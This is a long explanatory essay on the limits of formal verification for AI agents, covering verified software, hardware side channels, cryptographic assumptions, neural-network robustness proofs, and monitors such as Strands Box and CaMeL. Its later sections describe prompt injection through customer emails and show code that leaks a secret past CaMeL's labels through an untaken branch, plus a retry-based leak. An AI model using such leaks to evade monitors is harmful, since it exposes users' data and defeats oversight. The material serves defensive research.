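Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three systems whose makers had proved them correct. All three coordinate several computers, even when messages go missing. The researchers found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. The researchers found none in the verified protocol logic, where systems of this type usually have their most difficult bugs.

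Fonseca and colleagues then built a tool to test the boundaries between verified and unverified code, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Proof and testing complemented each other, because the testers did not need to look for bugs in the code that had been proved correct. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* recounts the same pattern in an earlier study of C compilers, where random testing found bugs only in CompCert's unverified front end and none in its verified optimisation passes.

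The memory error in Lean's runtime that surfaced during the 2026 attack on lean-zip was an overflow like the one in the refund example. The runtime calculates how much memory an array of n bytes needs by adding 24 to n. When n is close to the largest number the machine can hold, the sum wraps round to about 23, so the runtime reserves about 23 bytes and the program then tries to read n bytes into them. A 156-byte archive that declares an enormous size can trigger the error. A refinement proof of the runtime would have had to deal with this case, but Lean's developers wrote the runtime in C++ and had not verified it.

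Verified cryptographic code has similar limits. The security company Cryspen maintains a library that includes the new encryption and signature standards designed to withstand quantum computers. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Cryspen explains that it has verified many of the core modules for these standards but not the whole library, and that the code also relies on system libraries and on operations built into the compiler. Cryspen writes this code in Rust, and in late 2026 Anthropic's models found a previously unknown bug in the Rust compiler. Help Net Security does not link the bug to Cryspen's library, but the bug shows that compilers need checking too.

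In the same round of tests, the models found flaws in two components that check other code. One was the part of Linux that inspects small programs before they run inside the kernel. The other was Caliptra, a design for the part of a chip that checks the machine's basic software at start-up. The Caliptra flaw could let the chip run software that had not passed this check. An attacker could use it to replace the kernel at start-up, and theorems about the original kernel would not cover the replacement.

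Such cases explain why some experienced users of formal methods remain cautious. Inc. Russia reports that the testing company Antithesis spent millions of dollars on formal verification and that its own tests still found defects in the code afterwards. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is very optimistic about the technique but takes little confidence from the claim that a system is "formally verified", because people use the phrase for very different things. The buyer of an AI agent would need to know which components the proofs cover, what the proofs establish about those components, and who has tested the boundaries of that coverage.

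### When hardware departs from the model

Formal methods can cover hardware designs as well as software. Engineers write chip designs in languages such as Verilog and can prove, for example, that a multiplication circuit gives the right answer for every pair of inputs. According to Inc. Russia, chip makers including Nvidia are testing a proof-writing AI agent that handles Verilog. Proofs about a design treat each signal as exactly zero or one, but the finished chip holds electric charge that can leak.

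Rowhammer exploits that leakage. Memory chips store bits as charge in tightly packed rows, and reading one row repeatedly and quickly can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows until a bit flips. Suppose the refund record for a booking is 15,000 pence and an attacker changes its highest set bit from 1 to 0. The record drops by 8,192 to 6,808 pence. The code still works exactly as proved, but it will now pay up to £131.92 more, for a total of £281.92. Memory that detects and corrects flipped bits makes this attack harder, but its protection has limits, and a proof can account for it only if the designer includes it in the model.

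A side channel leaks information through a physical effect of a computation, such as the time it takes or the power it uses. The best-known recent example is Spectre, made public in 2018. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and running them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the early work may have moved data into the cache, a small, fast memory. By measuring which reads are fast, an attacker can work out which memory the processor accessed and sometimes recover a password or an encryption key. A model that describes only the official results of each instruction cannot represent this leak, which is why seL4's confidentiality theorem covers storage inside the kernel but not timing.

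Cryptographers often write code whose choice of instructions and memory addresses never depends on a secret, and they can prove that a program has this property. The property prevents timing leaks as long as the processor's speed depends only on those instructions and addresses. In 2024 the GoFetch attack showed that this assumption was false for some Apple chips. These chips treat some values in memory as addresses and fetch the data stored there, so timing could depend on secret data even though the programs still had the proved property. One response is to include more of the hardware in the model used for the proof.

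Chip makers rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to build a complete model of a chip, and they change their designs often. The travel company can avoid part of the problem by running the refund check on a separate machine that runs no outside code, since Rowhammer and cache attacks are easiest to carry out from code on the same machine. Special hardware can also provide evidence of which code a remote machine is running, which matters most when agents from different companies deal with each other.

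### Why cryptographic proofs need unproved assumptions

Suppose the travel company lets its agent pay more than £200 if a manager has signed an approval. A digital signature scheme lets anyone check the approval, while only the manager's secret key can create it. The usual security proof, called a reduction, also puts numbers on the link between forging a signature and solving a hard problem. In some schemes, a forger who succeeds with probability ε after seeing q signatures yields a method that solves the problem in about the same time with probability at least ε/q. If nobody can solve the problem in that time with probability above δ, then

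**ε ≤ q × δ.**

With about a billion signatures (2³⁰) and δ = 2⁻⁸⁰, the forger's chance of success is at most 2⁻⁵⁰, or less than one in a thousand trillion.

The reduction is proved, but the value of δ is only believed, because nobody has proved that the problems behind practical signature schemes are hard. Even a proof that P ≠ NP, the central conjecture about hard problems, wouldn't be enough, because it would show only that some problems have hard instances. Cryptography needs nearly every randomly chosen instance to be hard.

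The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used belief of this sort, held that any method for solving 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle with n true-or-false variables, needs time that grows exponentially with n. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted it with a machine-checked proof, and researchers found simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Many theorems about the difficulty of other problems had assumed the hypothesis and lost their support. Deployed cryptography had not relied on it. RSA depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and mathematicians have known faster-than-exponential factoring methods for decades. Engineers allow for those methods by choosing longer keys.

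The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 affect cryptography in current use. The companies say the weaknesses have always existed. If any affected scheme had a security proof based on the weakened problem, the proof contained no mistake, but its assumption was too strong from the start. Outsiders can't yet tell which proofs this applies to, because the companies named no algorithm. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that the US National Security Agency wrote of "a significant threat", while three federal bodies said in a joint notice that they had found no immediate and widespread one.

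Both companies are moving to newer standards, which use different mathematics and aren't affected by the weaknesses. But these standards also depend on problems that nobody has proved hard. In its copy of the joint statement, Anthropic (2026) gives the usual reason for trusting a cryptographic system, that it has survived repeated attempts to break it. Such evidence from testing can't rule out a successful attack later. Decades of failed attacks by human mathematicians are weaker evidence about what an AI will find, especially after a year in which AI settled many problems that people had failed to solve. Better code verification doesn't help, because a perfectly verified program can implement a scheme that an attacker knows how to break.

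Engineers can still limit the damage from a false assumption. The travel company could require two signatures on each approval, from schemes based on unrelated problems, so a forger would have to break both. It could also write its software so that either scheme is easy to replace, which would have made the December announcement much less urgent for it.

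## What can be proved about the neural network itself?

Developers have an exact description of a neural network, just as they do of a kernel. The network consists of multiplications, additions and a few simple functions, applied to numbers learned in training. A proof about the code and hardware can show that a machine does this arithmetic correctly, but not that the answers are good, because nobody chose the learned numbers to meet a specification. Researchers can still prove some properties of a network's answers, mostly for small networks and for rules that a computer can check.

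### Proving that small changes don't matter

An attacker can often change a photograph too slightly for people to notice and still make an image classifier give it the wrong label. Local robustness rules this out around one input. A network f is locally robust at x, with radius r, if

**f(x′) = f(x) for every input x′ within distance r of x.**

Here f(x) is the label the network gives x. Distance can mean the largest change to any one number in the input, or the ordinary straight-line distance. The definition doesn't require the label to be right, so a classifier that labels every photograph "cat" is perfectly robust. Each proof also covers only one photograph and the inputs within the chosen distance of it.

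The simplest way to prove local robustness is interval bound propagation, which replaces each input number with a range and works out the range of every later number from it. Most of the networks that researchers verify use the function relu(z), which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Take a toy network with two inputs,

**y = relu(x₁ + x₂) − relu(x₁ − x₂),**

and suppose it approves a request when y is above 0. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5 it gives y = 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, so it approves. The table shows the ranges when each input may change by up to 0.1 or by up to 0.4.

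| Quantity | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| x₂ | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| relu(x₁ + x₂) | 1.3 to 1.7 | 0.7 to 2.3 |
| x₁ − x₂ | 0.3 to 0.7 | −0.3 to 1.3 |
| relu(x₁ − x₂) | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0 to 1.3 |
| y | 0.6 to 1.4 | −0.6 to 2.3 |

To get the lower bound on y, the method subtracts the highest value of the second term from the lowest value of the first. With radius 0.1 this gives 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6, which proves that the network approves every input in the range. With radius 0.4 it gives 0.7 − 1.3 = −0.6, so the proof fails even though y is positive throughout the range. For y to equal −0.6, x₁ would have to be 0.6 in the first term and 1.4 in the second. Interval bounds allow this impossible combination because they are calculated separately for each term, although both terms contain the same x₁.

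Interval bound propagation is sound, meaning it never proves a false statement, but it isn't complete, because it can fail to prove a true one. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes how a complete method can split the problem into cases. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then y = 2x₂, which is at least 0.2. If x₁ < x₂, the second term is 0 and y = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.7. Therefore, y is positive in both cases.

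Better bounds can sometimes make the split unnecessary. When x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.3 and 1.3, relu(x₁ − x₂) never rises above the straight line 0.8125 × (x₁ − x₂ + 0.3). Putting this line in place of the second term gives

**y ≥ 0.1875x₁ + 1.8125x₂ − 0.24375,**

and the right-hand side is never below 0.05 in the range. This calculation succeeds because it carries x₁ and x₂ along instead of reducing everything to ranges. It is called linear bound propagation, and the best tools combine it with splitting.

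### How far exact verification reaches

If the bounds leave n of a network's ReLUs undecided between their two cases, a complete method may have to examine 2ⁿ combinations. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A method that was fast on every such network would therefore also give a fast way to solve every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody knows whether such a method exists.

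*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that shows why verifying a network can be hard. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester turns 3-SAT puzzles into networks. Each true-or-false variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. One output reaches 1 if the inputs solve the puzzle, and another rises above 0 if any input isn't exactly 0 or 1. A tool that can tell whether the first output can reach 1 while the second stays at or below 0 can therefore tell whether the puzzle has a solution. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was disproved in October 2026, so the worst cases may be less hard than people had assumed, but no known method is fast on all of them.

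Many practical cases are much easier than the worst ones. Katz and colleagues verified several properties of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 ReLUs with two possible states each, which gives about 10⁹⁰ combinations. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains how their tool avoids checking most of them. The tool sets the ReLUs aside, solves the remaining linear equations, and often finds that a ReLU can only be in one state. Some of the original checks took days and a few never finished. The 2026 competition allowed about two minutes for each of these checks.

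In 2025, eight teams entered this annual competition, which had 25 sets of problems, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In 2026 the winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up settled 3,108, and two researchers had built it in two months by having Anthropic's Claude write the code. These are some of the networks in the main track, with their size in parameters, the numbers a network learns:

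| Task | Parameters | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences sent to a chatbot | 4,000 | 1,080 |
| Advising aircraft how to avoid collisions | 13,000 | 186 |
| Classifying small images with a transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 200 |
| Classifying small images with a convolutional network | 3.6 million | 200 |
| Classifying full-size photographs | 138 million | 18 |

The 94% is weak evidence about the networks that companies use, because researchers propose problems that today's tools have some hope of solving, and the entrants vote on which ones go into the main track. The largest network in the table appears in only 18 problems, and some of those allow only a single pixel to change. The transformers in the table, the type of network behind language models, have two or three layers. Llama 3.3, a language model from Meta, has 70 billion parameters, about 900,000 times as many as these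 transformers.

Networks that are easy to verify tend to be less accurate. Ladner and colleagues give figures for classifiers trained specially for verification, using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. One labelled 83.5% of the pictures correctly, and the winning tool could prove that 66.0% would still get the right label if an attacker changed each colour value by up to 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of up to 8, labelled 57.2% correctly, and the tool could prove this for only 35.5% when changes were that large.

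The tools contain bugs. In the 2026 competition, the fourth-placed tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan relies on a small checker that examines every proof. The competition doesn't yet require tools to produce proofs that such a checker could examine, though the organisers want to require them eventually. Many of the tools also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so an input very close to the boundary between two labels can get a different label on another machine or with another version of the software.

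### From pictures to language

Suppose the travel company wants its agent to recognise every way of asking "Am I talking to a robot?", so it can answer truthfully. One set of competition problems covers this question. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with 30 inputs classifies the list. The researchers generate many rewordings of a sentence and find the smallest box containing all their lists. A tool then tries to prove that the small network gives every point in the box the same label.

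Such a proof covers infinitely many points, but a customer may word the question in a way that falls outside the box. The proof also takes as fixed the language model that turns sentences into numbers, and doesn't show how well the model does this.

Researchers have made less progress with whole language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies bounds to GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. The method checks whether the model's most likely next token, a word or part of a word, stays the same when the numbers that represent the text change very slightly. For changes of up to 0.002, it certified 40% of the samples. This figure depends on a safety factor of 2, which the researchers chose by experiment. A factor of 1.5 certified 54% but produced some wrong certificates. With a factor of 2, they found none in 450 tests on GPT-2 and a smaller model, which is good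 evidence that the certificates are correct but not a proof.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that formal methods of this sort still work only on small networks, and that most defences for language models have no provable guarantee. But it predicts that researchers will become able to verify individual properties of models with billions of parameters.

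### Adding noise to get a guarantee

Randomized smoothing avoids the problem of size by changing the classifier instead of analysing it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to an input many times, run the network on each noisy copy and return the most common label. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the network gives label A with probability at least p_A, and it gives each other label with probability at most p_B. They prove that the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same for any change to the input smaller than

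**R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),**

measured in straight-line distance. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is therefore about 0.64. An attacker limited to this radius could change one colour value in a picture by about 163 on the 0-to-255 scale, or a thousand of them by about 5 each.

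The formula works because a small change to the input shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. For a network with two labels and a change of length d, the worst case is a flat boundary between the labels, at right angles to the change. The probability of label A then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), where Φ reverses Φ⁻¹. This stays above one half as long as d is less than σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A), which is again 0.64 in the example. Cohen and colleagues prove that nobody can guarantee a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

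The theorem assumes nothing about the network, so it applies to networks of any size. But nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so the user has to estimate it from a sample of noisy copies and accept a small chance, which the user chooses, that the certificate is wrong. An attacker can't change this chance because the defender generates the randomness, as with the refund agent's six-digit code.

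Cohen and colleagues built a smoothed classifier that correctly labels 67% of the pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For 49% of the pictures, it provably keeps the right label under any change within radius 0.5. At radius 3, they could guarantee the right label for only 12%.

Distance is a reasonable measure of similarity for pictures, because two photographs that differ only slightly show the same thing. It works badly for language, where "Cancel my booking" and "Don't cancel my booking" differ by one word, while two requests for the same refund may share hardly any. A proof that similarly worded texts get the same answer could therefore guarantee the wrong behaviour.

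### Bounding how often a language model breaks a rule

A language model can give different replies to the same prompt, because at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and the program around it usually draws one at random. *BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) calculates bounds on the probability that the whole reply obeys a rule. The method requires a rule that a computer can check on any text, and if the start of a reply breaks the rule, every continuation must break it too.

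Suppose the travel company's rule is that replies must not mention an amount above £200. For one email, the model has a 70% chance of starting its reply with "Sorry", a 20% chance of starting with "£80" and a 10% chance of starting with "£500".

- **First token.** Every reply that starts with "£500" breaks the rule, so the probability of obeying it is at most 90%.
- **After "Sorry".** The model ends the reply here with probability 90%. This makes 63% of the total certain to obey the rule and leaves 7% open.
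- **After "£80".** The model ends the reply here with probability 95%. Another 19% is now certain to obey the rule, and 1% remains open.

The probability of obeying the rule is therefore between 82% and 90%. BEAVER keeps extending the most probable unfinished reply. Its bounds are valid whenever it stops, and they have no confidence level because they come from adding up the model's own probabilities.

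Sampling gives a weaker result. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) shows how to calculate a confidence interval for the probability of a harmful reply from sampled replies. By its formula, 1,000 harmless replies in a row establish with 99% confidence only that this probability is below about 0.53%, and they cannot show that it is above zero. Nazeri and colleagues therefore steer their search towards tokens that are likely to lead to harm and add up the probabilities of the harmful replies they find. The steering is only a heuristic, but the sum can never exceed the true probability, so this method can prove that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe.

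Suresh and colleagues first tested BEAVER on four models with between 4 and 70 billion parameters, using three kinds of rule. The first required correct answers to mathematical word problems. For Qwen3-4B, the smallest model, they showed that the average probability of a correct answer was between 34.3% and 35.6%. The second prohibited replies containing any email address from a list leaked from the energy company Enron. They called a prompt risky if they could prove that the model's probability of obeying the rule was below 90%. For Qwen3-4B, they found 67 risky prompts out of 100, while a method that added up the probabilities of sampled replies found only 15. For the third rule, which concerned insecure code in the language Rust, they found 68 risky prompts out of 204, while the sampling method found 9.

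A revised version of the paper covers five models and adds a rule against toxic language. For each rule, the researchers used 300 prompts designed to provoke violations. When Llama 3.3 had to complete C and C++ code, BEAVER classed 155 prompts as risky and 25 as safe, and left 120 undecided. A typical check took about two minutes.

The researchers also tested two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When the code in the reasoning obeyed the security rule, the final answer was still risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other. People who judge such a model's safety by reading its reasoning would miss these violations.

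These results are impressive for models of this size, but they would give the travel company little protection. "Safe" means only that the model obeys the rule with probability at least 90%, so an attacker who could try the same prompt ten times might have up to a 65% chance of at least one violation. The replies in the revised tests were at most 32 tokens long, much shorter than most emails. Every new customer email also creates a new prompt to check. BEAVER needs the model's probability for every possible next token, which companies that query a model over a network don't normally get.

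If a computer can decide whether a reply breaks the rule, it is simpler for the company to check each reply before sending it, as it does with refunds. Such checks outside the network can give much stronger guarantees. Suresh and colleagues argue that BEAVER is most useful before a developer publishes a model's parameters, because after publication nobody can force users to keep a check in place.

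### Why "causes no harm" is not such a rule

BEAVER's rules depend only on the text of a reply, but harm also depends on what happens afterwards. "Your flight leaves from Terminal 2" can make a customer miss the flight if it is false, and no program can tell whether it is false from the sentence alone. The program would also need a world model, which raises other problems.

Researchers therefore replace harm with a property a computer can check. For toxic language, Suresh and colleagues use a classifier called Detoxify and count a reply as a violation if it, or any opening part of it, scores 0.5 or more. BEAVER's bounds then apply to Detoxify's classifications. If Detoxify misses a cruel remark, BEAVER counts it as obeying the rule, and the proof is still correct. Detoxify is itself a neural network, so an attacker may be able to fool it with small changes. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge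 that their results depend on the quality of such checks and note that ordinary benchmarks have the same weakness.

Another difficulty is that later words can make earlier ones harmless. A reply might begin "Send your card number to this address" and continue "is what a scammer would write". BEAVER and the method of Nazeri and colleagues assume that a reply which has become harmful stays harmful. A rule that bans the phrase altogether satisfies this assumption, but it also prevents the agent from quoting the phrase in a warning.

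### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some researchers argue that guarantees about AI behaviour run into a limit that no amount of computing power can remove. They rely on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties that depend only on what a program does, not on how its code looks, and that some programs have and others lack. For any such property,

**no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether the program has the property.**

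The standard proof in the appendix of *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) also applies to refunds. Suppose a checker could determine, for every program, whether it approves every refund request. For any program M and any input w, we can write a new program that runs M on w and, if M finishes, approves the request it received. The new program approves every request if M finishes and none if M runs forever. The checker could therefore determine whether any program finishes on any input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this, so the checker cannot exist.

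*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) extends Rice's theorem to agents that interact with their surroundings. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) proposes teaching students that the theorem means guarantees of "aligned" AI behaviour "can never be total". *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) uses a related result, Gödel's incompleteness theorem, to question whether robust security and alignment can be achieved.

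This is a good argument against anyone who claims to sell a checker that can judge every possible AI system, but a much weaker one against proofs about one particular system. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) states the question as whether "a fixed algorithm" can decide the property for any program it receives. An engineer can still write a program in a way that makes it easy to prove correct, as the developers of seL4 did. Gödel's theorem doesn't rule this out either, because it shows only that some true statements have no proof in a given system, and the statement an engineer cares about may not be one of them.

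A checker can also avoid the limit by sometimes returning "don't know". Interval bound propagation does this when it fails to prove that y is positive. If the checker is sound, a company that runs only the programs the checker accepts stays safe, but it will reject some safe programs.

A ReLU network has a fixed size and no endless loops, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a single pass through it. Questions about that pass are decidable, as all NP-complete problems are, so a complete method will always reach an answer given enough time. Questions about any real agent are also decidable in principle, because its memory is finite. The obstacles to proving that today's language models are harmless are their size and the lack of a specification.

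The theorem matters more when an agent writes new programs and runs them. No checker that must handle programs of every kind can accept every safe program and reject every unsafe one. A company could still insist on proof-carrying code, but the agent then couldn't run any safe program for which it failed to find a proof. How much useful work that would prevent depends on how good AI becomes at finding proofs.

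## Can an agent's actions be bounded whatever its model decides?

Nobody can yet prove that a large language model will behave well, but a company can limit what happens when it doesn't. The proof for the refund check assumes nothing about the model, so it would hold even if an attacker chose every word the model produced. Researchers and cloud companies now build larger versions of this check, which cover whole sets of tools and track where each piece of data came from. These checks can enforce any rule that ordinary code can evaluate, but not one that depends on what a message means or whether a customer is telling the truth.

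### Three requirements for a reference monitor

In a 1972 report for the US Air Force, James Anderson set out what a reference monitor needs before anyone can rely on it:

- Every action passes through it.
- The programs it controls cannot alter it.
- It is small enough for people to verify completely.

The refund check is only a few lines long, so it easily meets the last requirement. It would fail the first if the agent also had the password to the company's bank account, and the second if the agent could edit the record of past refunds.

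Bounding an agent's actions is harder with a general-purpose monitor. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) describes an open-source container for agents that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division, released in October 2026. The operating system's kernel confines the agent, and the agent's commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic go through four checkpoints, which refuse any action that no rule permits. All four write to one shared history, so a rule can depend on what the agent did earlier. For example, a company can cap payments at $100 a day, or block outgoing web requests once the agent has read a customer file with any tool. Services can also be configured so that the agent holds only placeholder passwords, and the network checkpoint swaps in the real ones as a request leaves.

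Strands Box only partly meets Anderson's requirements. If a user gives the agent direct access to a file, reading or changing that file bypasses the checkpoints and is not recorded in the history. The checkpoints also contain complicated code, including two interpreters. AWS has tested and fuzzed this code, but its engineer Marc Brooker concedes that "more code means more opportunity for bugs", and that a bug in it could let an agent break the rules.

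### From checking each action to a theorem about every state

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, generalise the refund proof. They describe the agent's surroundings as a set of states, a finite set of actions, and a function that gives the next state for each state and action. The monitor works out the state an action would lead to and refuses the action if that state would break a rule. If the starting state obeys the rules, it follows by induction that

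**reachable states ∩ states that break a rule = ∅.**

In this design, the agent must express each action as logical constraints, and an automatic solver checks them against the rules. Suppose a customer has already received £150 and the model requests another £80. The constraints r = 150 and x = 80 contradict the rule r + x ≤ 200, so the monitor blocks the payment.

Wu and colleagues treat the model itself as the attacker. They assume that it knows all the rules, can plan many steps ahead, and may split a forbidden action into harmless-looking parts or try to change the rules. Their guarantee depends on these assumptions:

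- The model can affect the outside world only through the monitor.
- The model cannot alter the solver, the rules or the code that translates actions into logic.
- The memory and hardware of the trusted computing base are intact.
- Nothing leaks through side channels.
- The next state depends only on the current state and the action, as the formal description says it does.

The last assumption is easy to overlook. If an employee refunds a booking by telephone while the agent is working on it, the state changes without any action by the agent, and the check may use an old total.

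Wu and colleagues tested their monitor on a series of money transfers and on a 12-round attempt to get data out of a simulated company. No attack succeeded, the monitor blocked no legitimate actions, and the core calculation took 0.44 milliseconds on average. Two scenarios are not much evidence, but the guarantee depends on the proof and its assumptions rather than on these tests. The method doesn't need Gödel's and Turing's theorems, because the solver only has to establish facts such as 150 + 80 being more than 200. The paper still presents the method as an application of those theorems, in which a forbidden action becomes a "logical paradox".

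### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

A limit on payments doesn't stop the agent from emailing one traveller's itinerary to another. A hostile email could request this, and an attacker may find wording that gets past a filter for suspicious language. It is more reliable to treat text according to its source, regardless of its wording. Willison proposed doing this in 2023 with two models, one that has tools but never reads untrusted text and another that reads untrusted text but has no tools.

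Debenedetti and colleagues built on this idea in 2025 with a system called CaMeL. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, describes how CaMeL works:

1. A planning model reads only the trusted request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from an untrusted document, the interpreter asks a quarantined model to extract it. This model has no tools and can only return a value.
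4. The interpreter tags each value with its origin and with who may see it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that examines the tags and can refuse the call.

For the travel company, the trusted request would be its own standing instruction to handle refund emails. The program might extract a booking number and an amount from each email, look up the booking, pay the refund and write to the customer. If an email adds "and send me Ms Khan's itinerary", it may well mislead the quarantined model, but that model can only return a false booking number or amount. The program has no step that sends an itinerary, and the email can't add one. If the false booking number is Ms Khan's, a policy can still block the program from sending her booking details to the email's sender.

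A sandbox that controls only which services an agent can reach can't make this distinction. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that once an agent may send email, an injected instruction can put sensitive data into a plausible message. But CaMeL's planning model has to write the program before it knows what an incoming email contains, so CaMeL suits routine refunds better than an email in which a customer raises four unrelated problems.

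Papers differ on how much CaMeL reduces an agent's usefulness. AgentDojo is a benchmark that gives agents everyday tasks and hides hostile instructions in the material they read. CaMeL stops nearly all attacks on this benchmark and completes a comparable number of tasks, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss of usefulness "comparatively modest". Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found a much larger loss in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, when they reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. Switching on CaMeL's policies reduced the share of tasks completed from 67% to 37.5% with one language model and from 71% to 37.5% with another.

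CaMeL still keeps its two models apart when the policies are off, so neither figure describes an undefended agent. This separation alone stopped all but 5 of 622 attacks, and with the policies on, none of 588 succeeded. In these tests, adding the policies stopped fewer than 1% more of the attacks and lowered task success by about 30 percentage points. The size of that drop is uncertain because there were only 16 tasks, and the margins of error are over 20 points either way. The attacks also came from a fixed set of nine, so a real attacker who looks for the remaining gaps could do better.

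Banking may be an unusually hard case for such policies. In an example from Garby and colleagues, a user asks an agent to find a friend's payment details on the friend's website and send $50. A strict policy would block the payment, because the details come from an untrusted page and untrusted data can't decide where money goes. Refunds raise the same problem, since the booking number and the amount come from a stranger's email.

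### A leak through code that doesn't run

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, which labels data and blocks flows that the labels forbid. CaMeL has no proof that its labels catch every flow, and Garby and colleagues found two kinds that they miss. One uses a trick that computer scientists have known for decades. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a customer's bank balance is above £1,000, and gets the agent to run a program like this:

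```
tmp = True
rich = True
if balance > 1000: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email(attacker, "rich!")
```

If the balance is £5,000, the third line changes `tmp`, and CaMeL labels `tmp` secret. The fourth line then does nothing, so `rich` keeps its original value and its public label, and the email goes out. If the balance is £500, the third line does nothing, the fourth sets `rich` to false, and no email goes out. The attacker learns the answer either way, although CaMeL never labelled `rich` secret. It should have been labelled secret because of an assignment that didn't happen, which a monitor that tracks only the code that runs can't detect.

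The other leak is outside the interpreter. When a policy blocks a program, an ordinary Python loop around the interpreter tries again, and nothing tracks the information that reaches the loop. A secret can determine whether the policy blocks an attempt, so each attempt can reveal the answer to one yes-or-no question about the secret. Twenty such answers are enough to work out a balance of up to about £1 million to the nearest pound.

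### A theorem for every program in a language

Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language called LLMbda to close such gaps. It has built-in operations for prompting a model, copying or clearing a conversation, and running code that the model wrote. Every value and the conversation with the model have labels, which can mark them as untrusted, secret, both or neither. A result gets the labels of everything that influenced it, including the conditions that decided which code ran. The interpreter stops the program before a branch that depends on a secret can add a message to a public conversation. Relabelling the conversation at that point, as CaMeL relabels variables, would reopen the leak.

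Garby and colleagues proved in Lean that every program in the language has a property called noninterference. This means that an observer who sees only public results should not be able to tell apart two runs that differ only in their starting secrets. The researchers had to adapt this definition in two ways.

The theorem compares how likely each visible outcome is under each secret, because a language model picks its words partly at random. The same program with the same secret can produce different replies, so a difference between two single runs may be due to chance.

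It also makes an exception for programs that never finish, including those the interpreter stops. The interpreter may stop a program because of a secret, so the observer can learn something when no result arrives. Almost all guarantees of this kind make the same exception. An agent can write and run new programs, and no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will finish.

Let μ and ν be the probabilities of the visible outcomes under two different secrets. If a program doesn't always finish, they add up to less than 1. The theorem states that some third set of probabilities ω exists, also adding up to at most 1, such that

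**μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q) for every outcome q.**

Suppose the refund agent's replies have these probabilities, depending on the contents of another traveller's file:

| Outcome | File A | File B | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Approved" | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| "Refused" | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| No result | 20% | 20% | – |

The larger values for the two replies add up to 90%, so a suitable ω exists and the theorem allows this difference, since the unfinished runs could account for all of it. If the agent always finished, each column would add up to 100%, and any difference between them would push the sum of the larger values above 100%. The theorem therefore requires identical probabilities for programs that always finish. For other programs, Garby and colleagues prove that the statistical distance between the two sets of probabilities is at most the average chance of getting no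 result. In the table, the distance is 10% and the bound is 20%. An agent that almost always finishes can therefore leak only very little in one run, but an attacker who can run it thousands of times may still learn something.

The proof uses an imaginary interpreter that skips a computation as soon as its label becomes secret and substitutes an empty value. This interpreter never uses the secrets, so it gives the same probabilities for both files. It also finishes at least as often as the real interpreter, and each visible outcome is at least as likely. Its probabilities can therefore serve as ω.

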